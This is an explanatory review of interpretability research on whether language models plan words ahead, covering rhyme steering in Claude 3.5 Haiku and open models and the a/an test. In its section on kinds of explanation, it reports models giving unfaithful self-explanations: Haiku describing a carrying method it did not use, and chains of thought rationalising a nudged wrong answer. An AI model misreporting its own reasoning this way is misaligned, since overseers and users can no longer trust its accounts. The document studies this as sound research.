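# Latent planning in language models and what their explanations leave out

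## How language models write, and what counts as planning and as explaining

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network may also use latent planning, which means that it selects a later word internally, without writing it out, and then chooses the words in between so that the later one fits. When people ask a model how it arrived at an answer, it gives an explanation that may not match what happened inside the network. The explanation could easily omit a plan that the model never wrote out.

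Researchers may find that they can read a future word from the network's internal state, that the network uses that word in choosing what to write, and that the model's own account leaves the word out. Each finding needs its own evidence, because a network can carry information that it never uses, and a model that does plan could in principle report the plan correctly.

### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The network uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token it could write next. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then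 picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after that layer. The attention part moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, compares it with a key from every position open to it, and adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. In a model that writes text, a position has access only to itself and to earlier positions. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each vector separately, with no access to the others. Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it, so something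 that an early layer wrote can survive to the end.

A network that emits one token at a time need not choose its words one at a time. The hidden state at each position has to produce the next token, but it can hold much more information than that. Because attention only reaches backwards, new tokens don't change the earlier hidden states, and every later position can read them. A word that the network picks at the end of one line of verse therefore stays available throughout the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, stores important information on newline tokens, full stops and other punctuation. However, layer 20 at a later position, for example, reads earlier positions as they stood after layer 19, so lower layers at later positions can't read anything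 the network works out only in its top layers.

A more principled objection, which Kambhampati and co-authors made in 2024, is that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in any principled way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, accept that this applies to internal planning too, but reply that simpler, heuristic planning is still possible, since people are poor planners in general and still plan ahead when they speak. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because a cap on the work per token limits how elaborate a plan can be but does not stop some of that work from concerning a later token.

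### What counts as planning

The unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" can naturally continue with "an accountant". To write "an" because of "accountant", the model must already represent the noun in some way before writing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds one of its tests from sentences like this and defines latent planning by two conditions. First, the model must hold an internal representation of a goal word (or concept) that causes it to write that word at position $n + k$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $k > 1$. This is forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that licenses the goal word, which is backward planning. In the example, the representation of "accountant" must cause the model to write both "an" and "accountant".

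Forward planning can occur without backward planning, as in another of their examples. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and disabling that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital of Texas, so the early representation of "Austin" does not influence that word.

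Maar and colleagues also distinguish forward from backward planning. In forward planning, the model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later goal tokens, and in backward planning it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. A property can be as general as a rhyme sound, without specifying a word. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the representations are in hidden states and explicit when the model writes them out. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, they apply a causal test only to "successful" planning: the representations must help cause the goal token, and the tokens in between must make it more likely. Read strictly, their definition of forward planning therefore includes a network that merely encodes a future rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen's does not. The difference is small in practice, because both teams look for an intervention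 that changes the outcome before they claim a plan.

Showing that a model plans requires an intervention, because a classifier could predict many of a model's future tokens from its hidden states even when the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The accountant sentence has a milder version of the same problem. The prompt contains the words "financial records", and a classifier could predict the noun by learning what usually goes with them, whether or not the network itself had used that association.

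A critic might also say that "an accountant" is a single stored phrase, which the network retrieves whole, as it would a long word split into two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen answer with a second task, in which "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". The verb has to agree with a number that the model has not yet written, and networks seem unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. This weakens the objection in general, but can't rule it out for any particular noun phrase. In both tasks the goal word comes only two tokens ahead, the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows. A rhyme at the end of a line, such as "rabbit" in the Claude 3.5 Haiku couplet that much of this research starts from, is much further ahead.

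### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states alone. If it succeeds on fresh text, that shows only that the property can be recovered from those states. Barez and colleagues say that probing cannot show that the model uses the property, and they also warn against concluding from a probe's failure that the information is absent. Success is harder to interpret when the probe is more powerful, because it may compute the property itself from partial information. A simple linear probe is less likely to do this, but its success still doesn't show that the network uses the property, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records that as a common belief. Amnesic probing extends the method with a causal test. Researchers take the direction $w$ that the probe relies on and subtract it from the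 hidden state, $\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$, then check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the information mattered, provided the subtraction removed nothing else, but unchanged behaviour may only mean that the network held a second copy.

Steering changes a hidden state by adding a vector to it. To get their vector, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token position, at the end of a new line that calls for an "-ick" rhyme, should push the next line towards "-ain". If it does, that position and layer form a planning site, a place where changing the hidden state changes the goal word. This evidence is causal, so it is much better than a probe's, but it leaves doubt about what the vector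 altered. At the last word of a line, the vector might change the network's record of the sound it has to match, which would change the rhyme even if the network had not yet planned anything. A large enough push can also drive a hidden state to values that never occur in ordinary use. And the vector may not be the only representation of its concept, or a complete one. Barez and colleagues point out that although other researchers found a single direction that turns refusals on and off, the network may represent refusal in other ways too.

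Activation patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with its counterpart from a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes the method as needing two prompts and three forward passes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the hidden states, runs the Colosseum prompt for comparison, then runs it again with one saved state copied in to see whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original part was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If an output needs components A and B together, restoring A alone achieves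 nothing, although A is necessary. *PatchLens* is therefore wrong to treat an unchanged output as a sign that the information lay elsewhere. Redundancy can make the necessity test understate a component's role, since one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that backups can make up about 70 per cent of the effect lost when researchers disable a component. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds the parts that identify the leader but misses those that register that the answer is a country.

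Researchers can also use patching to study the choice of article. If they copied the whole hidden state at "is" from the accountant sentence into "Someone who studies living organisms is", "a" (for "a biologist") would presumably become "an". But the copied state could have carried the noun, the finished choice of article, or both. To separate these, researchers need units smaller than the whole hidden state. Single neurons are poorly suited to this because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate an MLP while keeping only a few of its own units active at once. These units, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept each, such as the word "rabbit". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that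 layer and all later ones. They use these features to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, output tokens and leftover errors. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the strength of its connection to $t$, so a researcher can follow a path from "financial records" through "accountant" to "an".

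An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the real network, because researchers build it from a stand-in model. In the best stand-in for an 18-layer test model, transcoder features replaced every MLP, and the next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back so that the outputs match exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction and does not show that the mechanisms match. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can trace what moved from one position to another but cannot explain why the network attended there. This gap matters for research on planning, where much depends on later positions attending to the planning site. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They test the hypotheses by suppressing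 or injecting features in the original model and observing its output, and they fix the feature labels before measuring the results. A graph that has not been tested this way is weaker evidence than one successful patch.

### Kinds of explanation, and how they fail

Models explain themselves in at least three ways, and it matters which one a study examined. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model can attend to this reasoning while writing the answer, so it can help produce that answer. A self-report comes after the answer, when someone asks how the model reached it, so it cannot have contributed to the answer. It could still be accurate, because the model can still attend to the hidden states that produced the answer, but researchers have to test whether the report draws on them. The third kind is a general description, such as "I predict one word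 at a time from patterns in my training data". A model can produce this from what people have written about language models, and it can be true in general without explaining how the model reached a particular answer.

A model's explanation may not closely match how it did the task because, according to Lindsey and colleagues, it learns the two differently. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to do the task through the gradual adjustment of its weights. An explanation may then be plausible (it seems reasonable to a human reader) without being faithful (it matches the process that produced the output). This also applies to a written chain of thought. In earlier studies, models nudged towards a wrong answer often produced reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues count this as a form of planning, because the answer is in place before the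 reasoning begins and the reasoning leads up to it.

Explanations can fail by omission, by contradiction or by invention. Suppose a model writes "an accountant" and, when a user asks why it chose "an", replies that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. The reply is true and relevant, but if the network represented the noun before it wrote the article, the reply omits that step. Contradicting what the network did is worse. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and traced one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and a parallel one that worked out its last digit. But the model said it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. An explanation invents a step when it reports one the network never performed, such as a calculation the model claims to have made when it actually worked backwards from a target answer. The carried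 1 may well be an invented step too, since one explanation can fail in more than one way.

These charges differ in how hard they are to prove. To show an omission, a researcher needs evidence that the missing step took place and affected the output, so a probe alone is not enough. To show a contradiction, the researcher needs to know enough about the real process to see that the account is incompatible with it. Invention is usually the hardest to show, because it requires evidence that a step did not happen, and an attribution graph with error nodes and frozen attention can easily miss a step that did.

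A forward pass involves so many operations that even a good short explanation leaves out almost all of them, so we also need a standard for which omissions count as failures. A missing step counts against an explanation if the user asked for it, or if leaving it out would mislead the reader about why the model gave its answer. In the addition test, the question was "Briefly, how did you get that?" The request for brevity would excuse leaving out the rough estimate, but not describing a different method.

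## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line

In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and an opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They had the model pick its most probable token at every step, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and complete a line that makes sense after one about a carrot.

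A model could write a rhyming second line by improvising. It would choose plausible words one at a time and consider the rhyme only at the end, when it would pick a word that suits both the sentence and the sound. The sentence may then reach its end with no sensible rhyme available, but a good enough model could often succeed this way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the team set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected to find two parallel paths through the network, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word.

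The team was looking for evidence that the model does not plan, but found that it does. This counts only a little in the result's favour, because they acknowledge that they did not preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the output token "rabbit" back to its source. The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there feed a group of features at the newline that represent rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". Before the model writes any of the second line, those features activate others for particular words that could end it, including "rabbit" and "habit".

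The group of sounds is loose, and matching "it" alone would make a weak rhyme for "grab it". The full graph also contains features that favour words with an "ab" sound like the one in "grab", which helps explain why both candidates match on two syllables. How a network that has only processed text represents these sounds is a separate problem. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a study of sound representations in the open model Llama 3.2, criticises the Haiku work for not examining them rigorously. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the first step of the path, and researchers can still test what the "rabbit" features do once they are active.

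The candidate features for "rabbit" at the newline affect at least two later points in the line. At "starving", where the unfinished line ends, they activate features that promote writing "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the word "like", three words before the rhyme, and found that the same "rabbit" features promote a group of comparison features there, which respond just before phrases such as "like a". This makes sense as a way of writing towards the goal word, because a simile lets a line about a man's hunger end with a rabbit. This influence on an earlier word also meets the condition that Hanna and Ameisen later set for backward planning.

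Some parts of the circuit work against "rabbit". In the late layers, the researchers found a feature that becomes active just before "rabbit" and lowers the probability of that token, while raising the probabilities of fragments such as "ra" and "bit". They suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they are not sure. The path from "it" to "rabbit" therefore heavily simplifies a much larger graph. Because that graph describes a stand-in network, the plan is so far only a hypothesis about Haiku.

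### Changing the plan at the newline

Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing features in Haiku itself. They suppressed a feature by steering negatively on it, which switches the feature off and also pushes the hidden state away from the concept. To inject a feature, they steered positively on it.

The researchers first kept the second line fixed and measured only the probability of its last word. At the newline, they suppressed the planned words and rhyme sounds and injected others in their place. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word, the seventh after the newline.

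Next, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn. To inject "green", they used a feature they had found at the equivalent point of another poem. This feature responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelt. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

This is the most informative experiment in the study, mostly because of the part that added "green". The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the newline, so they could be suppressed only there, but the researchers could add the "green" feature at any position. If that feature simply made the model more likely to write "green" next, adding it should have worked best at "starving", immediately before the last word, but it did nothing there. The natural explanation is that later positions get the goal word by attending to the newline, so adding a goal word anywhere else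 has no effect.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which tried to reproduce this experiment in small open models, contains the main published criticism of it. Lindsey and colleagues gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and they ran the position test on only one poem. The missing strengths matter for the claim that steering at other positions has no effect, because a strength that is too weak at one position may be enough at another. In Jacopin's own experiments, the best strength varied 25-fold across combinations of model and transcoder. He also found that the choice of feature to inject could change the size of an effect by four orders of magnitude, and the original experiment relies on one hand-picked "green" feature. These criticisms give no reason to think the result is wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment to check, because Haiku and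 the 30-million-feature transcoder are both proprietary.

To test whether the plan shaped the rest of the line as well as its last word, the researchers went back to "like". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model preferred a transition that suits "habit" instead. They then repeated the earlier interventions, let the model write the entire second line, and estimated how often each final word occurred from 500 samples per experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model restructured the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a line ending in "green" that Anthropic describes as sensible but no longer rhyming.

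The lost rhyme is evidence that the injection did more than change the network's record of the sound it had to match. If it had changed only that, the line could just as well have ended in "seen" or "between". The model wrote the word "green" even though it broke the rhyme, which suggests that the newline holds something close to a specific word. With five hundred samples, these lines are very unlikely to be due to chance, although they all continue the same opening line.

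### Twenty-five other poems

To test whether the effect was specific to the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into the model on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The paper gives no baseline here either, but this hardly matters, because a second line about moonlight or a stack of books would almost never end in "rabbit" by chance.

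Lindsey and colleagues printed eight of the successes, two for each of four poems, and their quality varies a lot. After a first line about the silver moon and its gentle light, the "green" injection gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is better verse than the line the model would have written unprompted. The "rabbit" injection in the same poem gave "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which is also good. "Green" worked well in a poem about rain too, giving "And all the world is wet and green". But in a poem about boxes of books, the model wrote of shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green", and in one about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green" and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", which are grammatical but close to meaningless.

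The weaker lines rely on constructions that accept nearly any word. Three of the four "green" lines join the word to another adjective with "and", and three of the four "rabbit" lines introduce the animal with "like a". The model did adapt its grammar to the injected word, preparing a place for an adjective in one case and a noun in the other, so the injection did more than add a word to the end of an unchanged line. But the model often fitted the word in the easiest way available, which suggests that backward planning in these samples can be quite shallow. None of the eight lines rhymes with its first line, so the injected word overrode the rhyme every time.

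One of the printed successes doesn't end in the injected word. The "rabbit" version of the rainy poem is "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Either the researchers counted near-synonyms as successes or they misplaced this line, and the paper doesn't explain which. If they counted by meaning, the 70 per cent figure somewhat overstates how often the lines ended on the exact word. The line also suggests that the "rabbit" feature can represent the idea of the animal, with the exact word chosen later.

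The 70 per cent figure measures how often Haiku follows a goal word that researchers have planted, not the share of poems it plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the model's own planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have failed to capture the relevant features in the rest, or that the model may not always plan. The study does not establish which explanation is right, so the true share of poems with a plan could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, assuming the researchers have interpreted the features correctly.

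The carrot couplet is also a selected case. Lindsey and colleagues say their method worked for only about a quarter of prompts, and that their case studies are a biased sample because they all come from those successes. Anthropic adds that understanding the circuits for even a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort, which probably explains why the detailed evidence comes from so few poems. Maar and colleagues call the study qualitative, which seems right for the circuit itself. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, so the couplet is evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme but doesn't show how often it does.

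### Whether "planning" is the right word

Jacopin separates the result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, well before the rhyme, and features for the rhyme word are active there before the line begins. He argues that the first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because an intervention just before the last word can bias the output directly without changing any plan. His experiments support this, since even randomly chosen features in small open models usually had the most effect right before the predicted word. A single effective position is therefore weak evidence of planning. The Haiku result is evidence of planning because of where that position was and which features were found there.

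In the printed Haiku samples, the injected word comes at the end of the line, after several words that lead up to it. This is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that injecting a word at the newline just forces the model to write that word next. That did happen in Jacopin's models, where the injected word often became the first word of the new line and the rhyme didn't change.

The topic alone would not explain why features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same place. Carrots bring rabbits to mind, but "habit" has no special connection with carrots and was active because of its sound. Features that only register a topic should also be active at many positions, and these were active only at the newline. The topic explanation fits the "timid hare" line better, because the injection there seems to have set the line's subject more than its final word. Even that line may count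 as planning, since the definition that Hanna and Ameisen use allows the goal to be a concept.

By that definition, the carrot couplet counts as planning, because one representation causes both the last word and some of the words that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that the model does more than predict its own future output, because it represents several possible endings and writes a different line when the researchers push it towards one of them. The evidence for several endings is good, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", "habit" took over.

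"Considers" is harder to justify. Nobody has shown that the network compares the two words, for example by working out what line each would need and which would read better. Both features could be active simply because the first line is associated with both words, and the stronger association could then determine the rhyme. Planning often means thinking through the consequences of each option before choosing, and the study has no evidence that Haiku does this. It found a simpler process, in which the network selects a goal word early and then writes towards it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this gap, listing as an open question how a model could represent more complex goals, since a fixed set of features, one for each possible ending, presumably could not do so.

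Researchers looking for the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes in many of them, but Hanna and Ameisen found little planning when Qwen3 models completed couplets, and Jacopin could not change the rhyme by intervening at the newline in any of the four models he tested. He sees this as a limit on where the finding applies, not a refutation, because he believes Haiku is hundreds of times larger than his models.

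### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since studied the couplet again with a newer model and a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks in which the first writes a short English description of a hidden state and the second tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards each pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original, and the finished pairs recovered about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the hidden states.

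The description of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the newline after "grab it" mentioned a hungry rabbit and the word "habit". But it also quoted lines of verse and a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that are not in the prompt. The researchers warn that these descriptions often include invented details. A description like this is about as good as a probe's reading, and perhaps worse, because the network that writes it could infer that a poem about a carrot may well end with a rabbit.

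So they ran a causal test. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both the original and the edited version back into hidden states. The difference between the two, $\Delta$, gave them a direction for steering, which they added to the real hidden state $h$ at the newline:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \,\|h\|\, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

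Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, no line ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This partly replicates the Haiku finding. The newline in Opus 4.6 has some influence over a rhyme several words later. However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, with an added vector at least half as long as the hidden state, and some of the results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also changed the carrots to cheese, so the vector carried a new subject as well as a new ending, and some of the mentions of mice may have come from the subject. The most striking part of the original result was that other positions had no effect, and this test doesn't show that because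 the researchers steered only at the newline.

They also tried a cleaner intervention, replacing the whole hidden state at the newline with the one rebuilt from the edited description instead of adding a vector. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse", as long as they did it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. For Haiku, this is the best confirmation so far, because it reaches the same position and layer without using the transcoder or requiring a choice of steering strength. It is not independent, though, since Lindsey, Ameisen and several others worked on both studies.

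Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why steering Opus 4.6 worked only some of the time: the plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or their second network may rebuild it imperfectly. Opus 4.6 may also simply have been recalling a famous example, in which case it had no rhyme to plan. Without steering, it completed the couplet with exactly the line that Haiku had written. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training.

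## Which open models plan rhymes, and where the plan is held

Researchers need open models, whose weights anyone can download, to independently check the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Five teams have looked for planned rhymes in such models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal and report it even in models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; "27B" in a model's name means 27 billion of them), but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what their tests can detect.

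### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For nearly all of them, they tested both the base version, trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They chose ten rhyme families, groups of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". Each family had 105 first lines, most of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

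To steer from rhyme family $A$ to rhyme family $B$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they computed

$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{A \to B} = m\left(\bar{x}^{(\ell,i)}_B - \bar{x}^{(\ell,i)}_A\right), \qquad m = 1.5$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the average hidden states over the lines that end in each family. They then added $s$ to the hidden state of a new line, at one layer and one token only, and let the model write the second line.

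As an invented example, suppose one number in the hidden state averages 0.2 over the "-ing" lines and 0.6 over the "-ight" lines. The matching entry of the steering vector is 1.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.6, so adding it moves a typical "-ing" line from 0.2 to 0.8, past the "-ight" average. The team found that overshooting slightly works more consistently than using a multiplier of 1, and suggested that the overshoot makes up for errors in the estimated averages.

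In one test, Gemma2 9B followed the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards an "-ight" rhyme, it changed every word after "above" and wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The team sampled 50 versions of the second line for each test line. In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are poor at rhyming anyway. For each model and pair of rhymes, the team used the layer and position where steering worked best, so these results show how much steering at one token can achieve at best.

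The vector may also encode what the lines are about. Lines that end in "night" or "light" probably mention darkness and lamps more often than lines that end in "king", and the difference between the averages would include that. The team replaced some training lines when too many ended in the same word, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

### Testing whether a line prepares for its rhyme

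A changed rhyme is at most evidence of forward planning. To detect backward planning, Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test, which checks whether the words in the middle of the line suit the rhyme at its end. They take a second line the model has written, remove its last word and the whole first line, and have the model fill in the missing word.

One couplet begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every". Without "brick", only these remaining words could make an "-ick" word more likely. The team compared how often the model produced the original rhyme against how often words from the other rhyme families appeared by chance.

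All the models scored above chance. The team then repeated the test on lines the models had written under steering, and the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did for unsteered lines. Steering had therefore changed both the last word and the wording before it to suit the new rhyme.

However, the test cannot show how early this preparation began. The word "golden" alone could be enough to make the model produce "light" again, so a model that only began preparing for the rhyme at the second-to-last word could still pass. A model could also score well without any planning, because a first line about the night will often lead to a second line about the night, which may suit "light" or "bright" anyway. The steered version partly controls for this, because the first line and its subject stay the same, but the vector itself may still introduce a new subject.

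To see when steering began to affect the second line, the team compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each token. When they steered one couplet from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, Gemma3 27B's most probable word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". The two sets of probabilities were still similar at that point, so the early influence was small. Steering generally influenced larger models more, but model size made much less difference to how early the influence began.

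The team also traced how the rhyme reaches the second line in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which can each attend to different positions. The researchers steered at the newline in layer 27 and saved the outputs of two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the same two heads' outputs with the saved ones at a point where the steered and unsteered lines were about to diverge.

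For the couplet about the brick house, the steered line ended in "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". The researchers compared the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, for the first token of each ending. Without steering, "sun and rain" was 2.6 points behind, and with steering it was 5.48 ahead. With only the two heads' outputs copied in, it was 4.61 ahead, so the heads recovered

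$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the steering effect. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59 to 93 per cent. In one of them, the heads recovered 66 per cent of the effect but the model still favoured its original ending. The team had chosen positions where steering made a large difference, so these four examples show a route that the rhyme can take without establishing how important it is across whole poems.

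Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline. But they contribute much to the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. This matters for the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen, who found something similar in Qwen-3.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a cleaner test of backward planning than a rhyme, because grammar determines which article fits the noun. Maar and colleagues wrote questions that suggest one noun from a pair, such as "elephant" and "whale", and then, at the end of the question, steered the model towards the other noun. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards a noun that begins with a vowel did the opposite.

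Steering towards the second noun produced that noun much less often than would a question suggesting it. The team infers that the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers. The steering vector may also contain the choice of article directly, independent of the noun, as may happen when patching a whole hidden state.

Hanna and Ameisen could separate the noun from the article because they used transcoder features. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, but only the 14B model did as well with "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a".

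The small models failed even though they had the facts they needed. In the version with "is" and "are", they produced the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", but didn't use that number in time to choose the verb. This is the best argument for treating backward planning as a separate ability, one a model can lack even when it can produce the right answer.

The researchers then looked for planning features, which they defined as features active at "is" that either promote the planned noun or respond mostly to texts that contain it. When a model had correctly written "an", setting its planning features to zero made it less likely to write "an". When a model had wrongly written "a", raising the features to five times their usual activation sharply increased the probability of "an", but raising random features did not. Neither intervention made much difference when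 "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

An "accountant" feature might also promote the token "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features again but froze all the other features, so the boost could not work through them. The effect became much weaker, and boosting made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. So the noun features seem to work largely by activating other features that choose the article. This makes the a/an result the clearest case of backward planning in an open model, though it spans only two tokens.

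Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often get "an" wrong. These models had far fewer planning features active in the examples they got wrong than in those they got right, while the 14B model had many active in both. The 4B and 8B models therefore seem to have the later part of the mechanism, but they often fail to activate the noun early enough.

The ability does not extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where models had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, no model scored much above 60 per cent on "la", and interventions did little because few planning features were active. Chinese measure words, which depend on the noun that follows, gave better results. Replacing the planning features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word as expected in up to 52 per cent of cases, although the researchers had only ten sentences to work with. They conclude that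 models learn to plan one common task at a time.

Maar and colleagues tried the verb task on Gemma3 27B, with questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and an answer that begins "Now there". Steering the model from 3 towards 1 on this question made it write "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have changed the number as well as the verb. But this prompt was unusual. Across the ten test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb in only 9.4 per cent of samples, and one prompt at 93 per cent could account for almost all of that.

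### Why two teams disagree about couplets

Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent if only the vowels had to match. The researchers traced successful rhymes back through the network and found that the model writes the first part of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that become active shortly before a line of verse finishes make the model attend to the end of the first line. The model then brings the features for the rhyme sound from there into the second line.

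Interventions support this account. When the researchers boosted the near-end features early in the second line, models larger than 0.6B parameters produced the rhyme more than two words too early. When the researchers strongly suppressed the same features, these models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the couplets they had always rhymed before.

To change the rhyme, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line by −3 and added another rhyme's features at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then wrote the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This counts as evidence of forward planning under the paper's definition.

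They then tested whether the steered line had prepared for its new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, and had the model complete both while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after that line than after the original, but it did so about equally often. In the 8B and 14B models, steering had changed the words in the middle of the line more than random sampling would, but the new words did not clearly suit the new rhyme better.

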